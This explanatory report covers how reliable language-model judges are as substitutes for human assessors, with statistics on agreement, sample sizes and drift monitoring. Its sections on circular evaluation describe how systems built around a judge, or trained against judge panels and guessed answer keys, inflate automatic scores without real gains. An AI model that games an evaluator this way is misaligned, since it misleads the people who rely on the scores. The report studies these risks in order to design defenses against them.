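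In *TASTE*, the test of AI safety proposals, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The 95% interval is 50% to 70% if the pairs are independent, but they aren't, because they involve only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs. If this overlap halves the effective sample, the interval widens to between 46% and 74%. The human estimate of 77%, from 85 pairs, has an interval of about 68% to 86%. It is therefore unclear whether Fable 5 does better than guessing, and the data don't support using it in place of a researcher.

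A test with 92 pairs is also too small to certify a good judge. With a margin of 5 points below the human rate of 77%, a judge would have to show that its agreement is above 72%. A judge that was truly as good as people would pass only about a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 480 pairs.

Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored only 48% when it used little reasoning, and that no other model did clearly better than chance. In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, a score has to fall below about 40% before luck is an unlikely explanation, so small differences between models near 50% mean little. Still, the rerun gives no sign that newer models do better. Anthropic, which published the original test, makes Fable 5 and so had an interest in it coming first, though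 the main result is unfavorable to every model.

Low agreement with experts doesn't prove that a model has poor judgment. A commenter on Baig and colleagues' forum post objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model could not search the web, so neither may have given a considered opinion. When results are available, they are a better standard than opinions. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) scored models' experiment design by how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, the models worked on eight fixed problems and could learn from each experiment before designing the next. Success on this test doesn't show that a model can choose between problems before anyone has run an experiment, as a funder has to.

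### Matching the labels to the stakes

The numbers in the table are minimums for independent random samples, 95% confidence and, where a test is involved, 80% power. Where people often disagree, each item may also need several labels.

| Use of the ranking | Claim | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A provisional list that people will soon replace | Agreement is above the floor, with 10 points to spare | About 90 pairs |
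| Classroom marks that a teacher can change | Agreement is above the floor, with 5 points to spare | About 400 pairs |
| The same, when human agreement is unknown | The judge loses at most 5 points to a second person | About 620 pairs with two labels each |
| Replacing one of several people who label items | The judge's labels are non-inferior (AltRA-Test) | 100 to 150 items with three labels each, and more for two-way choices |
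| Marks that nobody will review | Serious errors affect fewer than 1% of judgments | 300 checks with no serious error, or 473 with one |
| Marks for pupils from five groups | Agreement is above the floor in every group, with 5 points to spare | About 700 pairs per group |
| A public leaderboard | One of two systems 10 Elo points apart is better | About 7,500 votes if only direct contests count |
| Ten grants for 200 applicants | The judge has buried no more than two of the best ten | The judge's top 30 applications and 107 of the other 170 |
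| Regulated qualifications in England | AI can be the only marker | No number is enough under Ofqual's definition |

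## Checking again after the model has taken over

An audit tests one version of a judge against particular people on particular items, and all of these can change afterwards. Suppose a judge agrees with teachers on 60% of pairs that include a very short essay and on 88% of all other pairs. If one pair in ten includes a very short essay, overall agreement is 85%, above the required minimum of 78%. If a new exam raises that share to four pairs in ten, agreement falls to 77% and the judge would fail, although neither the judge nor the teachers have changed.

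People's preferences can also shift, though in the Baltimore survey the ranking of questions hardly changed in a year. A supplier may replace the model, and a newer model doesn't always rank more like people do. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the newer and larger Claude Opus 5.5 ranked the systems less like voters than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. A different sample of votes might narrow that gap, but a team that upgraded without retesting wouldn't have known about it.

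The last cause, and the hardest to deal with, is that people whose work is ranked learn what the judge ranks highly. Pupils can write longer essays if those rank higher, and the developers of a search system can go further and build the judge into the system.

### How an evaluation becomes circular

Clarke and Dietz warned in 2024 that this would undermine automatic search evaluation. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, later described it as a cycle:

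1. Researchers compare a judge with human assessors on existing systems. The two leaderboards agree, so the researchers approve the judge.
2. Developers add the judge to their own systems, for example to re-rank results before a user sees them. The results get better, by human standards as well.
3. Most systems come to contain the judge or to train on its output. The judge is now scoring lists that it, or a close relative, has arranged.
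4. Scores increasingly measure how closely a system follows the judge. Developers keep whatever raises the score, including changes that people don't value, and the cycle repeats.

Step 2 produces a real gain, so developers have no reason to avoid it. When Clarke's team re-ranked the TREC 2024 baseline system's results using a language model's relevance grades, the system rose from ninth place to fourth when scored with human labels. The problem comes from using the same signal to build a system and to score it. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, the keyword ranker, which would give BM25 a perfect score whatever its quality.

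The leaderboard doesn't show the problem. Scores rise, new systems beat old ones, and the original tau of 0.89 is still correct for the systems the researchers tested. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that the drift therefore goes unnoticed and encourages more developers to adopt the judge.

Clarke and Dietz tested how bad this could get by re-ranking every system submitted in 2024 with UMBRELA's labels, then scoring the new lists with the same labels. Twelve systems got an nDCG above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. The table shows tau between the automatic and human rankings.

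| Systems ranked highest by people | Original systems | After re-ranking with UMBRELA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Over the top 60, the share of misordered pairs rose from about 8% to 18%. The last row makes the effect at the very top look clearer than it is. Agreement on the top 20 was already poor, and re-ranking lowered it by only 0.07. Five systems form only ten pairs, and a random order would give a tau of −0.40 or worse 24% of the time. Re-ranking also makes systems more alike, so a second human panel would probably have agreed less about their order too. The simulation is also an extreme case, because the systems used the exact labels later used to score them. Real developers would usually have only an approximate copy of those labels.

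*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real submissions. It describes a report-writing system that discards sentences if they fail the evaluator's own citation check. On a 2025 TREC track with automatic scoring, this filtering raised the share of supported citations from 0.83 to 0.99, and all the filtered versions scored between 0.97 and 0.99. On another track, where people checked the citations, the paper's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the automatic scores seem to have been too close to the maximum to separate the filtered versions.

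### Why more judges or hidden labels may not cure it

Dietz argues that if evaluators add safeguards to make the judge harder to copy, developers can build the same safeguards into their own systems. For example, they can train a system against a whole panel of judges. Choosing judges from different companies helps less than it seems to, because the models learned from much of the same text. Varying the prompt doesn't change what the model rates as a good answer.

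Hidden labels fail if systems can guess them. In *Insider Knowledge*, the hidden answer key is a list of "nuggets", the facts that assessors want in a report. A model asked to list the important facts on a topic will often produce some of the same ones. When the researchers gave their system the exact key, it covered 42% to 65% more of the nuggets. This is again a limiting case, and part of the gain is a real improvement, because assessors wanted those facts in the report. The researchers compared two of the reports themselves and couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts.

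Even a judge that nobody has copied can't tell which of two answers is better if they differ only in something it doesn't know, so it becomes less useful as systems improve. Adding more judges with the same gaps in knowledge doesn't help. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* summarises an analysis by Arena in which twelve models judged 1,460 contests from 2026. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time, though noise in single votes must explain part of the disagreement.

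Developers can defeat each of these safeguards, but the argument doesn't show how quickly. To train against a panel of judges, they have to know which models are on it or get scores from it many times. Dietz and colleagues themselves recommend blind evaluation, which keeps the prompts and answer keys from developers.

According to Dietz, human judgment is the exception because developers can't build it into a system as a reusable part. This is only partly true, since companies already train reward models on millions of human votes, and systems can learn to please voters in ways that don't help them. But a model of past votes doesn't contain the labels people will give to new items next month, so the protection depends on fresh labels.

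### The case for replacing human assessors

*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* provides the main evidence against this. It used new queries that the judge, UMBRELA, could not have memorised, and compared fully automatic labels with fully human ones and with two mixtures. In one mixture, UMBRELA filtered the passages before people judged them. In the other, people refined UMBRELA's labels. Neither mixture correlated better with the human ranking than the automatic labels did, so adding people had no obvious benefit to justify the cost.

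Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, question whether human judgments are a reliable standard. They examined cases where a human judge and GPT-4o disagreed about whether a source supported a statement. A second, independent human judge agreed more with GPT-4o than with the first judge. This is good evidence that the model was at least as reliable as the first judge on that task.

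A campaign like TREC easily costs tens of thousands of dollars, as Farzi, Hagen and colleagues note in *Auto-Judge* (2026), and many teams would rather have a weak, cheap signal than none. As a compromise, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* recommends using the judge to find the variants that deserve human evaluation, and treating tests with real users as the best evidence of quality.

This evidence doesn't answer the circularity argument, because the agreement figures come from systems that mostly didn't contain a judge. The simulation by Clarke and Dietz shows only what could happen if every system adopted one. The field isn't split into two fixed camps, since Ian Soboroff of NIST co-authored the large-scale study and also wrote *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Measuring how far agreement has fallen requires new human labels on current systems.

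### TREC Auto-Judge

TREC now has a track that collects this evidence each year. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, in *TREC Auto-Judge*, proposed the following sequence:

1. Other TREC tracks collect answers from current systems.
2. The organisers remove the teams' names and pass the answers to anyone who has built a judge.
3. Each judge scores the answers and produces a leaderboard, before the human assessments are out.
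4. The organisers compare the judges' leaderboards with the official ones, using tau, top-weighted measures and agreement on single answers.

For 2026, TREC Auto-Judge released its test data on 26 August and closed submissions on 14 October. The comparison with human rankings will follow the TREC conference. This order prevents a judge from having trained on the labels used to test it. Testing on current systems also avoids approving a judge based on its results with old ones.

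Farzi and colleagues report baseline results on 2025 data for two open models from 2024 and a simple rule that scores answers by matching words, query coverage and length. Systems must help readers assess a news article in DRAGUN, give answers with citations in RAG, and write longer reports in RAGTIME. The table gives tau with the official leaderboard, with tau-AP in brackets.

| Judge | DRAGUN (28 systems) | RAG (51 systems) | RAGTIME, facts covered (59 systems) |
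| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rule | 0.53 (0.27) | 0.26 (0.08) | 0.38 (0.15) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.34) | 0.49 (0.21) | 0.69 (0.47) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 (0.36) | 0.51 (0.33) | 0.67 (0.44) |

On RAG, even the better model misordered about a quarter of the pairs. On DRAGUN, the simple rule had the highest tau, although both models did better near the top of the ranking. The RAGTIME figures are the best but the least informative about human rankings, because a tool running Llama 3.3 70B produced the official scores. They measure agreement between two automatic judges, and the Llama judge may have done slightly better than Qwen because it belongs to the same model family as the one behind the official scores. Newer models might do better on all three tracks.

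The choice of measure also makes a large difference. A combined judge for relevance and citations had an ordinary correlation of 0.97 with RAGTIME's overall scores but a tau of only 0.58.

Under the proposal, the organisers would name a best judge each year and encourage researchers to use it where human assessment isn't possible. Developers would then also know which judge to copy, so each endorsement should expire when the next round of systems arrives. In later years, the organisers hope to add adversarial tests and to predict when old human labels are safe to reuse and when new ones are needed.

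### A monitoring routine

A school or company can run a smaller version of the same check. It needs four things:

- **A random stream.** Each week, people label a few pairs drawn at random from everything the judge ranked. Only these labels count towards the agreement rate.
- **A targeted stream.** People also look at new kinds of item, sudden risers and verdicts that another model contradicts. These labels stay out of the agreement rate.
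- **A test for every change.** Nobody switches to a new model or prompt until it has passed.
- **A rule for going back.** Before launch, the organisation writes down what result returns the ranking to people, who makes the switch and what happens to rankings already issued. It also has to keep enough trained people to do the work.

For the third item, *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labeled examples that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the examples and labels don't change, any change in the gap between the labels and the judge's scores must come from the judge. Keeping the set fixed also limits what it can detect.

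| What has changed | Fixed anchor set | Fresh random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge or its prompt | detects it | detect it |
| The kinds of item | misses it | detect it |
| Items adapted to the judge | misses it | detect it |
| People's preferences | misses it unless people relabel the set | detect it |

To measure how an upgrade changes the judge's agreement with human verdicts, people need to label only the pairs on which the old and new judges differ. The other pairs can't affect the difference between the two agreement rates. Suppose the judges differ on 120 of 1,000 random pairs, and people side with the old judge on 70 and the new one on 50. Agreement has fallen by 20 pairs in 1,000, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 4 points to no change. Estimating the new judge's overall agreement rate still requires labels on the other pairs.

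### Why repeated checks need a different test

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing is wrong. Over twenty independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If every check reuses all the earlier labels, the chance is about 25%, but it keeps rising with more checks. *Who Drifted* describes the usual practice as running a 5% test on a rolling window every time a new observation arrives. Such a monitor will eventually raise an alarm about a judge that hasn't changed, and people who see many false alarms may ignore a real one.

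An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the auditor looks. It works like a gambler's balance. In an invented example, a school accepts disagreement with teachers' labels on up to 22% of pairs, and wants to notice a rise to 32%:

1. Start a score at 1.
2. For each new random label, multiply the score by 0.32/0.22, or 1.45, if the judge and the teacher disagree, and by 0.68/0.78, or 0.87, if they agree.
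3. Return to human ranking if the score ever reaches 20.

If the disagreement rate is exactly 22%, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler's bets are fair. If the rate is lower, the score shrinks on average. A score that starts at 1 and can't grow on average has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. This is Ville's inequality, and the one in twenty limit applies to all the checks combined.

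If disagreement does rise to 32%, the score takes about 120 labels on average to reach 20. A single test with a fixed sample would need about 115 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the same rise, so being able to check at any time requires only slightly more labels here.

The simple version is slow to detect a late decline because its score keeps shrinking while the judge works well. After 500 labels with 17% disagreement, the score would typically be below a billionth, and a later decline would take more than 1,000 labels to show. To avoid this, the school can divide the starting stake into twelve parts and begin a new score with one part each month. The parts still add up to 1 at the start, so the 5% limit holds for the year if the alarm goes off when their total reaches 20. A rise to 32% at the start of a month then takes about 210 labels to detect, because that month's part has to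 grow 240-fold.

*Who Drifted* runs two tests of this kind, one on the anchor set and one on current items, to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system it scores. For current items, it compares the judge with a stronger model, using only a sample to save money. An auditor checking for divergence from people should use human labels for those items instead, since the two models may share errors.

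The number of labels per week determines how long a bad ranking can last. Collecting 210 labels takes about five months at ten a week, and by then a school may have issued a whole term's marks. At fifty a week, it takes about a month.
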